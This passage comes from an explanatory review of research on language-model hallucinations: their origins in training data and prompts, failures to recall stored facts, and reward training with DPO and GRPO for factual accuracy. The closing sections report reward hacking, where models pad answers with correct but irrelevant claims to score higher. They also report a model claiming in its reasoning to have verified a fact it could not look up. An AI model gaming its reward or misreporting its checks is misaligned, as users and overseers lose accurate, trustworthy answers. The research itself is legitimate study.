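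In 83% of the statements, the model had misread or distorted the article, most often by getting a person or thing wrong or by changing what happened. Grammatical errors were rare. In one of the paper's examples of hallucination, Mixtral summarised a news story about a fire on a Mexican oil platform and wrote that the platform did not collapse. In the article, the platform's owner had denied rumours of a collapse, so Mixtral probably turned a denial into a fact.

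In the other 17%, the model had added something from outside the article. OLMo, the weakest of the ten models, made 11 of these 17 statements. The researchers then read 50 more of OLMo's errors and found outside material in 46%. If that rate also held in the first sample, about 24 of the 100 statements came from OLMo, and the other nine models added outside material in about 8% of their errors (6 of 76).

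This outside material could have come from the training data, so the researchers looked for it there. Of OLMo's additions, 87% contained a specific, searchable fact, and 30% added a date or other detail about time. For each fact, the researchers read ten relevant documents from the pretraining data, and they found no support for any of the facts. Ten documents is a small sample from a corpus of hundreds of millions, so the source of a fact could easily have been in a document they didn't read.

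For simplification, they read another 100 unsupported statements from models that scored at least 0.85. A statement could contain several kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Statements (%) | Severe cases among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model inserted new information | 49 | 94 |
| The model replaced existing information | 49 | 92 |
| The model deleted something, which made the rest unsupported | 7 | Not reported |

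An insertion was severe if it introduced a new idea, and a replacement was severe if it substantially changed the main idea. In a subtler example from the paper, the original text describes the racing driver Lehto as "returning" after an injury, and GPT-4 called him "recovered".

In 49 of the 100 statements, the error involved a specific term that the researchers could look up, and 65% of these terms occurred in pretraining data. This is weak evidence of where the errors came from, because a word like "recovered" would be in any large corpus.

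If most errors in summaries are misreadings of a text in the prompt, as the results suggest, giving models better sources will not remove them. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that models also need to get better at handling meaning.

### Does a match reveal the cause?

A corpus search can show that a fact was available to a model, but not that it affected the answer. Suppose C4 contained the correct college for 90% of all senators. About 90% of the wrong answers would then count as Type A even if the presence of the fact had no effect on errors. To support a claim about causes, the search would need to compare the senators whose education a model got wrong with those it got right, but Ravichander and colleagues traced only errors.

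The package names have the same problem. "My_class" and "your_module" are placeholders that a model could produce without having copied any particular page. A useful control would be a list of similar names that no model had produced. If half of those were also in C4, a 50% match rate for the models' invented names would be no evidence that the models learned them from C4.

HALoGEN's rules would class an error as Type A whether the fact appears once in the training data or in thousands of documents. A model has little chance to learn a fact that appears only once, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to get such facts wrong. If the model makes an error about a widely repeated fact, something went wrong later. Counting how often each fact appears would help separate the two cases, although only tests on the model itself can show what it has stored.

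Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that secret training data limits the accuracy of their results. A stand-in corpus may contain pages that a model was not trained on, or lack pages that it was. For code, missing pages are probably the larger problem. The Google researchers who built C4 removed every page with a curly bracket to filter out programs, and OpenAI's models were trained on far more text than OpenWebText contains. The share of package names that appeared in the Llama and GPT models' training data is therefore probably higher than the table suggests.

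The researchers also searched for facts as the models had stated them, but note that the training data could contain the same facts implicitly. For example, a document might describe Venzel as 30 years old in 1944 without giving her year of birth. Missing such facts makes Type C look more common than it is.

The tasks can't be compared directly because their rules differ. A package name needs to appear only once to count as Type B, two historical figures need only appear in the same document, and a false claim about a senator needs documents that support it. These rules explain part of why code shows many Type B errors while the senator task shows mostly Type A. The broad finding that models' errors do not all have the same origin holds up best. Invented meetings had almost no source in the data, most summary errors had nothing to do with missing knowledge, and many package names were in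 text that the models had probably seen.

To test directly whether certain documents caused an error, researchers would retrain the model without them and see whether it still made the error. Ravichander and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. Each experiment requires a new training run, which would be very expensive for a large model.

### Finding the trigger in the prompt

Changing the prompt takes much less work than changing the training data. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) change prompts to find which words set off a particular false statement. Abhilasha Ravichander and Yejin Choi co-wrote both this paper and HALoGEN.

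In one example, OLMo has to name a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model is more likely to answer Elton John, who is English. It relies on "successful singer" and "El" and gives too little weight to "born in New York". Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Elton John even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

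Sun and colleagues call a group of words like this a subsequence. The words keep their original order but need not be next to each other. The strength of the association between a subsequence and an output is:

association = log (P(output appears, given that the prompt contains the subsequence) ÷ P(output appears))

If a model names Elton John in 2% of all answers but in 40% of answers to prompts with a certain subsequence, the ratio is 20 and the association is about 3. An association of zero means the subsequence doesn't change how often the model names him. The model makes an error when the associations that favour a false output outweigh those that favour the correct one.

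On this account, the model is confidently wrong when the prompt has a strong association with the wrong answer and a much weaker one with the right answer. If neither association is strong, as with very rare facts, the choice is close to random. Sun and colleagues also show, for a simplified model, that frequent patterns in the training data influence learning more than rare ones do. That could explain some Type A errors, in which a common association overrides a correct but rare fact.

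The theory adds up associations as if they were independent, which is unrealistic because "New York" and "born in New York" overlap. Sun and colleagues present this part as an intuitive picture, not a rigorous proof.

To find a trigger, their method makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random words with similar ones, and records which variants still lead to the false statement. It starts with single words, keeps the 20 most strongly associated with the false statement, adds one more word to each, and repeats until it has a subsequence of the desired length.

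Sun and colleagues tested this method on HALoGEN prompts. They kept half of each prompt, filled the gaps with new text and measured how often the same false statement came back. They filled the gaps in four ways, including with random words and with sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. The table compares their method with the best existing method for finding influential words.

| Task | Llama 70B, new method (%) | Llama 70B, best other method (%) | OLMo 7B, new method (%) | OLMo 7B, best other method (%) |
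|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code packages | 47.5 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 33.5 |
| Biographies | 29.0 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| False presuppositions | 18.7 | 6.1 | 57.6 | 28.1 |
| Prime numbers | 70.4 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| Senators | 42.9 | 11.1 | 30.1 | 13.7 |
| Counting questions | 86.8 | 58.4 | 75.5 | 64.1 |
| Scientific references | 30.1 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 27.4 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the new method reproduced the false statement 46.5% of the time with Llama, against 19.8% for the best single alternative. With OLMo, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method because it searches for words that bring the statement back in many different prompts, which is what the test measures. The other methods look for words that influenced the answer to one prompt. Errors are also easier to reproduce in some tasks than in others. Half of a question about planets may be enough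 to make a model list the same planets again, which would explain why every method did well on counting.

Still, some errors persist when little of the original prompt remains. When Sun and colleagues kept a quarter of the words and replaced the rest at random, both models repeated the false statement more than 20% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper from its web link, and it instead described a famous paper about Adam, a training method. It still named the Adam paper when they kept only fragments of the link and put them after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

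These experiments give better evidence of cause than a corpus search because the researchers change the words and observe what happens. But they identify a cause in the prompt, not in the training data. To connect the two, Sun and colleagues went back to OLMo and Dolma. For each trigger, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the false output, and compared this share with how often the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match.

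That relationship is strong, but it is only a correlation and covers one small model. Some of it may reflect differences between tasks, because a counting question involves common words that appear together in many documents and also produces errors that are easy to repeat.

The result also shows a cause of error that HALoGEN's three types don't capture. Documents that mention both Elton John and *The Lion King* make the false answer that he was born in New York more likely, even though they are mostly accurate and none of them needs to contain that claim. HALoGEN would class the error as Type A if his real birthplace was in the training data and as Type C if it was not, but neither label would show that true sentences helped to produce the error.

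## Can we tell a fact the model cannot recall from one it never learned?

A Type A error in HALoGEN means only that the correct fact was in the pretraining data. The model may have stored the fact and failed to recall it, or it may never have learned it. Fixing the error requires a better way to retrieve the fact if the model stored it, and more training data, a larger model or a source to look it up in if it didn't.

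No reliable method exists for reading stored facts out of a model's parameters, and companies keep the parameters of their strongest models secret. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore infer what a model has stored from its behaviour. They assume that a model can most easily produce a fact in the context where it appeared during training. If a model can complete the original sentence but cannot answer a plain question about the fact, it has stored the fact but fails to recall it.

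### WikiProfile

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The start of the article, cut off just before Paterson's name, for the model to continue; the same text ending in a question |
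| Knowledge, in the article's order | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Knowledge, reversed | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions, each with four answers to choose from |

The model answers every question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. The model takes the encoding tests without reasoning first, so that it has less chance to work out the answer from other facts. It takes the knowledge questions both with and without reasoning. Each fact then has one of five profiles:

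- **Encoding failure:** not encoded and not known.
- **Recall failure:** encoded but not known, even with reasoning.
- **Direct recall:** encoded, and known without reasoning.
- **Recall with reasoning:** encoded, but known only with reasoning.
- **Inference without encoding:** not encoded, but known with reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning (the paper's results section gives 26–34%) and 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by retrieving encoded facts.

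Smaller models more often lack the fact altogether. Of the four Gemma 3 models in the study, the smallest (1 billion parameters) failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest (27 billion) failed to encode 23%.

When the strongest models get an obscure fact wrong, they have usually learned it but failed to recall it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 85% from the popular pages and 63% from the obscure ones. Reversed questions were also harder for most models, except when the models could choose from a list of answers. They had apparently learned the connection in both directions, though multiple-choice questions are easier to guess.

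The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 99.8% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 81%. Results for the same fact are probably correlated, which would make this effect smaller. The stricter rule does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded even when only the two questions in the article's order were counted.

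Taking the facts from Wikipedia also makes them more likely to be encoded. Developers tend to give Wikipedia a prominent place in pretraining data, so even a fact from a rarely visited page may appear many times in that data. The 95–98% figure may not hold for facts in local newspapers or technical manuals.

### Supplying the start of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give the model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. This token, which may be a whole word or only a few letters, is a much smaller hint than the original article. They tested 16 open models on English quiz questions with answers of at least two tokens. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, whereas a random first token lowered accuracy.

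The hint also gives away information. Asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, a model given "P" could guess Paris without having learned the fact. To control for this, Sok and colleagues gave four models a correct start and an incorrect one that suited the same kind of answer and was about equally likely, such as "P" and "L" for a city. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They evidently had some information about the right answer, but the margin is small enough that guessing could explain many of the corrected errors.

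### When the model does not seem to know

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, conclude that errors about rare facts come mostly from missing knowledge. They gave three models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. They selected 111 answers in which the model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. When they asked each question again on its own, the models gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111.

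The researchers also tested whether an early mistake leads a model to make later errors it could otherwise avoid. Suppose a model wrongly writes that Klara Venzel won the Lindqvist Medal, then describes the ceremony. The researchers would replace the claim about the medal with the correct fact and let the model continue from there. Correcting the first mistake cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%.

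But replacing the first fact with a different wrong one worked about as well as correcting it. Among the 97 answers that the models continued after both replacements, 55% had no later errors after the correct fact and 61% had none after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. The first fact clearly affects what follows, but correcting it does not seem to help the model recall other facts it knows. The choice of answers probably exaggerates the improvement too, because nearly all of them originally contained later errors, so almost any new continuation would have looked better.

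The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Sadi and colleagues tested only recall. A model that fails a direct question might still complete the sentence stating the fact in its original context, and the fact would then count as encoded under WikiProfile. Sadi and colleagues also asked only about facts the models had already got wrong, which made a low score likely.

How familiar the facts are probably explains much of the remaining difference. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as ALLaM-2-7B, which wrote 72 of the 111 answers. The study by Sok and colleagues used easier questions. When Llama retried the ones it had first got wrong, with reasoning and 16 attempts at each, it answered 59% of them correctly at least once. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, but the result suggests that small models also have many recall failures when the facts are more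 familiar.

Model size probably matters too, as the Gemma results show, but it can't explain everything, because the two larger models in Sadi and colleagues' study wrote the other 39 answers and got none of those questions right when asked again. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could give these models the opening of a document that contains each SimpleQA answer and see whether they can complete it.

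### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Asking a question several times provides another clue. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which suggests that it was guessing. A model that gives the same wrong date every time may have learned a false association. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) calls the varying errors transient and the repeated ones stubborn.

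Stubborn errors are harder to detect because many detectors look for disagreement between answers. Liew and colleagues instead add small random changes to the numerical form of the question. They then measure how these changes affect the gradient, which describes how training would adjust the model's parameters to make its answer more likely:

score = size of the original gradient × (1 − similarity in direction between the original and changed gradients)

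The researchers expect a memorised error to score high because it rests on a few narrow patterns, and a fact the model learned from many contexts to score low. To test this, they sampled five answers per question from two Llama models and kept the questions on which the answers agreed. Their method had a 70–78% chance of scoring a random error above a random correct answer, where guessing would give 50%. Semantic entropy, a standard measure of disagreement, had a 58–71% chance, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed the questions with the most disagreement.

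The new method needs access to the model's parameters and may raise false alarms on rare facts, which a model may also have memorised from a few examples. Its error rate is too high for it to replace checking, but it could help a person decide which answers to check.

A repeated wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model lacks the correct fact. A model might answer "Elton John" every time because of a strong association, even if it has stored his real birthplace. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* therefore tests whether a model ever answers correctly when researchers change the wording, the instructions or the way the model picks its words. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave at least one correct answer for 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. For another 36%, they were wrong every time and never expressed doubt.

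The 62% is weak evidence of stored knowledge. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rewordings correctly, and Llama only 13%. A model choosing at random among six plausible answers would do about as well.

### Falsehoods learned in later training

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) shows that models can learn false statements from their own reasoning, so some errors come from neither the pretraining data nor a failure of recall. In one example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer makes the model more likely to produce all of this text, including the false statement.

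Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on two sets of questions and collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model picked the falsehood before and after the training step. The rate rose an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for falsehoods the models had written about questions outside the training set.

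Models learned falsehoods about as strongly when they later corrected them in their reasoning as when they did not. The effect was largest for difficult questions, probably because the training method gives more weight to a correct answer when most attempts fail. The models also became 7 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was an option.

Besides the 5-point rise on a multiple-choice test, the falsehoods became more likely as free text, and they did not fade during another round of training. The rise on the test alone does not mean that models will repeat the falsehoods in ordinary answers. Searching pretraining data, as HALoGEN does, could not reveal this cause, because the statements first appeared during later training.

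No tested remedy removes the effect. A common penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point reduced the effect by only about half a point. Checking each statement in the reasoning might work better, but it would take a lot of resources. It might also discourage models from considering wrong ideas and then rejecting them, a habit that is useful in mathematics.

Later training can also make existing knowledge harder to recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on a specialised subject lowered its score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed about the same, but those tests cover other facts, so the comparison alone can't show that the model still knew the answers it no longer gave.

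### Which remedy for which error?

WikiProfile provides good evidence that reasoning before answering helps with recall failures, although it takes more computation. Training can also help. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward correct short answers, then tested the models on facts that were not in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30% to 46%. Ordinary training on the correct answers left it at 29%, so learning the expected style of answer does not explain the gain.

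The training mostly helped with facts the models could already produce occasionally. It corrected about 52% of errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier attempts, and 6–13% when it had never appeared. On SimpleQA, where the untrained models got only 4–5% right, accuracy barely changed. This fits Sadi and colleagues' view that small models lack most of these facts, although correct answers may also have been too rare for the training to work.

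Yang and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning, which avoids rewarding false statements made while reasoning toward a correct answer. But the reward gave no credit for "I don't know", so it may also have encouraged guessing.

A fact the model never learned has to come from outside the model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. On questions that the models never got right, methods that supplied outside information corrected only about 20% of the errors they detected, and the others corrected almost none. The outside information may often have lacked the missing fact.

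A model can instead admit that it doesn't know. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors where the model was wrong on every attempt and never expressed doubt fell from 36% to 4%. However, a question left that group if the model admitted ignorance in just one of many attempts. Training models to decline to answer is a separate approach with its own drawbacks.

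A model can also recall the necessary facts and still fail to use them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description, where one detail ruled out the wrong person. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. In 36–80% of these errors, depending on the model and how much it reasoned, the model had correctly answered separate questions about both scientists. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt cut the error rate to 3.4% or less.

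More reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on this task from 24% to 6% but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 2.5% to 3.2%. When a model had answered both separate questions correctly, it could already produce the deciding facts without seeing the profiles. An improvement after a search therefore does not prove that the model lacked the fact.

Most of these diagnoses require knowing the correct answer. They can help developers choose what to improve, but a chatbot can't use them to decide whether to reason longer, search the web or decline when a user asks a new question. It would need signals that are available without the answer, such as disagreement between attempts or the gradient score, and these still miss many confident errors.

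## How are claim verdicts turned into a training signal?

To train on claim verdicts, developers need only a score for each answer, not an explanation of the model's errors. Training then makes higher-scoring answers more likely. In offline training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores them, and developers train the model on this fixed collection. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers as it learns, and the verifier scores them before each update.

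Both routes aim to raise the reward without changing the model too much. A model that drifts far from its starting point may lose variety or end up writing unusual text that the verifier misjudges. Training therefore tries to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this trade-off between reward and drift. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

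Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two biographies of Klara Venzel, one with a reward of 0.8 and one with a reward of 0.5. The ideal trained model would write the better one 20 times as often as the other if β = 0.1, but only 1.35 times as often if β = 1.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this solution in reverse. If rewards determine how the probabilities should change, a change in probabilities implies a difference in reward. DPO can therefore adjust the probabilities directly, and only needs to know which of two answers is better. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

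loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ original probability of the better answer) − log(new ÷ original probability of the worse answer)])

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the new and original probabilities are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order influence each update the most.

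DPO ignores how much better one answer is than the other. It treats a pair of biographies with 80% and 79% of their claims supported the same as a pair with 80% and 20%. It also treats each answer as a whole, so if the better biography includes a false claim about the Lindqvist Medal, training makes that claim more likely too.

### Early offline methods

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built DPO pairs from claim verdicts. For their method, FactTune, they collected ten biographies of each of 296 people, scored them with FActScore, and labelled the higher-scoring biography in every possible pair as preferred. That gives 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in all, minus any ties.

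For people outside the training set, FactTune raised the number of correct facts in Llama 2's biographies from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut the number of errors from 5.2 to 2.0. The same scorer chose the training pairs and measured the result, so the model might have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues hired people to check answers from an older Llama model. Human-rated accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, and the FActScore estimate rose by a similar amount, from 67% to 92%. The trained models also wrote in a less conversational style and sometimes put life events out of order.

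Training on one kind of answer may not help with others. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained a Llama 3 model on pairs of biographies with several preference methods. Nearly all the methods improved the model's biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other material, such as questions with false premises.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training a model to prefer biographies more accurate than its own made it less accurate. They let a Llama 2 model look up information while writing, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used DPO to train the same model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote without lookup. Its score without lookup fell to 23.5, and its errors rose from 22 to 35 per biography. Training on pairs made only from the model's own biographies, written without lookup, raised the score from 39.1 to 41.6. The likely reason is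 that the looked-up biographies contained facts the model did not know, so it learned to state details whether or not it knew them.

Lin and colleagues also found that accuracy and helpfulness can conflict. Training a larger Llama 2 model on ordinary preferences made its answers more helpful but increased errors in its biographies from 27 to 35. Training on factuality pairs alone gave a higher FActScore than ordinary training (47.1 against 42.3), but a judge preferred its answers to the ordinary model's only 41% of the time. FLAME therefore uses both kinds of pair, and adds factuality pairs only for prompts that call for facts. It also changes the earlier training stage so that the model learns factual answers from text it generated itself. The full method had a FActScore of 47.9 and won 51% of comparisons.

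FactAlign, by Huang and Chen (2024), labels answers good or bad instead of comparing them in pairs. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Each sentence is also labeled separately, and is good only if the source supports all its claims. With this training, Google's small Gemma model wrote 135 claims per answer instead of 67, while precision rose only from 77% to 80%. F1@100 rose from 62 to 87, mostly because it counts supported claims toward a target of 100, which favors longer answers. By these averages, the number of unsupported claims per answer also rose, from about 15 to about 28.

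### Learning from fresh answers

Offline data go out of date as the model changes, because the scored answers no longer resemble what it would write. Huang and Chen collected new answers between rounds of training, and F1@100 reached only 77 when they stopped after the first round. Online training collects new answers throughout.

The usual online method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. It repeats four steps:

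1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

If four biographies of Venzel receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. Using the group's average instead saves a lot of memory.

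The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes small differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 would give the same advantages as the rewards above, even though a single mistaken verdict could easily cause a gap of 0.01.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the model then learns almost nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong. Larger groups give a steadier average reward and make it more likely that the rewards differ. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt than older methods for this reason. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt.

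GRPO limits how much one update can change the model, and it adds the drift penalty to the loss. For each word, the penalty is:

β × (r − log r − 1), where r = original probability ÷ current probability

The part in brackets is zero if the probability has not changed, 0.19 if it has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved.

### A reward with three parts

Chen and colleagues applied GRPO to long factual answers in August 2025 and revised their paper in July 2026. They wanted to improve the factual accuracy of models that reason before answering, because it had fallen in existing ones. On six sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning.

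Their reward uses the verdicts from VeriScore, with S supported claims out of T claims in all:

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0]

The first part is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. For the third part, the untrained model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

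The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. As Amatya and colleagues note, it also favours answers with more claims when precision is equal. The table shows the reward with λ and μ set to zero.

| Answer | S | T | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| A short biography | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 |
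| A long biography | 27 | 30 | 0.90 | 27 ÷ 31 = 0.87 |

The single safe fact, which has perfect precision, now gets the lowest reward. The two biographies are equally accurate, but the longer one gets a higher reward. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being right is higher than the current reward. For the short biography, that means any claim that is more than 82% likely to be right.

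The main model in the paper uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it has no separate reward for detail, only the first part's mild push towards longer answers. Winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, about as much as turning three unsupported claims into supported ones in a 30-claim answer.

Chen and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B and used about 7,000 questions written by a larger Llama model. For each of 3,000 questions, the 8B model wrote ten answers with reasoning, and they trained it to imitate the answer with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO, with groups of four answers.

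### Making the checks fast enough

An online method has to wait for the verifier before each update, and the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. GRPO on 4,000 questions with four answers each requires 16,000 checks, which would take about 22 days if run one after another.

Chen and colleagues cut the time to less than five seconds, which would reduce the total to about 22 hours. The original program runs most steps one after another. The new version sends all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor together, runs the web searches in parallel, and then sends all the claims to the verifier together. Several copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model share this work.

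Running copies of the verifier in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total work, so the method remains expensive. The copies ran on 32 high-end processors, in addition to the 40 that trained the model and generated its answers. At roughly 40 claims per answer, the training would also need about 640,000 web searches.

Offline training does not necessarily need fewer checks. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO, for which they scored ten answers to each of the same 4,000 questions, or 40,000 answers in all. But they could finish these checks before training started, so a slow verifier would not have left the training hardware idle.

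### Results on six benchmarks

The table compares the untrained Llama model with the DPO and GRPO versions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in helpfulness.

| Benchmark | Precision: untrained / DPO / GRPO (%) | Supported claims: untrained / DPO / GRPO | Win rate: DPO / GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
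| LongFact | 60.0 / 79.7 / 79.4 | 36.8 / 32.4 / 37.2 | 47.2 / 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 / 70.5 / 70.3 | 30.7 / 26.6 / 30.8 | 33.7 / 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 / 79.2 / 79.7 | 30.7 / 33.9 / 36.9 | 32.5 / 50.4 |
| Biographies | 25.9 / 46.6 / 47.1 | 10.3 / 12.1 / 14.8 | 48.3 / 59.8 |
| FACTORY, hard questions | 22.2 / 50.9 / 54.8 | 7.8 / 16.4 / 20.2 | 30.1 / 47.1 |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3 / 79.7 / 77.1 | 28.3 / 33.0 / 34.3 | 35.0 / 52.8 |
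| Published average | 45.0 / 67.8 / 68.1 | 23.5 / 25.7 / 29.0 | 37.8 / 54.4 |

After GRPO, average precision was 23 points higher than the untrained model's, and the number of supported claims was 23% higher. The 23% assumes that the untrained model averaged 23.5 supported claims, but its six figures average 24.1, which would make the increase 20%. Nearly half of the gain in precision came before GRPO, from imitating the best of ten answers, which raised precision to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5.

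DPO achieved almost the same precision as GRPO, so they differ mainly in helpfulness, where the main GRPO model's win rate was 17 points higher. The DPO pairs were answers of similar length but different precision, and their selection did not favour relevance. When Chen and colleagues ran GRPO without the relevance term, its win rate was 43.5%. Rewarding relevance therefore accounts for about 11 points of the gap, and training online for at most 6.

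In one of the paper's examples, a question about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the untrained model named the wrong founder and made up a figure for yearly emergency visits. After training, the model left out both details. In its reasoning, however, it wrote that it had verified the hospital's address before, although it could not look anything up. The verifier checks only the final answer, so the reward does not discourage such statements there.

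The FACTORY result is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the trained Llama model, had a precision of 22.3% on these questions and averaged 10.9 supported claims. The Llama model more than doubled that precision and wrote almost twice as many supported claims. It is unlikely to have learned so many obscure facts from 4,000 training questions, and its win rate was below 50%. It may have replaced some specific claims with general background that is easier to get right.

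The researchers used VeriScore for both training and testing, although different models extracted and checked the claims in each. A model that learned to write the kind of claim VeriScore readily accepts would therefore do well on both. No people checked the answers. Amatya and colleagues, who call the method FactGRPO, did not find similar gains in a smaller training run. Even so, other researchers have adopted the reward as a standard for comparison, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

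### How models exploit the reward

The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from versions of the model that Chen and colleagues trained with different parts of the reward. The figures are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
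| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

When the reward covered only precision, the model made fewer errors and more supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for detail raised precision and the number of supported claims further, but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Judged only on precision and detail, this version was the best of the five, but it was also the least helpful.

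Precision rose along with detail, although a model that writes more would normally be expected to make more mistakes, because it has to use facts it is less sure of. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had added correct general statements that had little to do with the question. In an extreme case from an early experiment, the answer about Leon Wildes turned into a lecture on immigration law. The drift penalty does little to prevent this, because general facts about immigration law are ordinary text that the original model could also have written.

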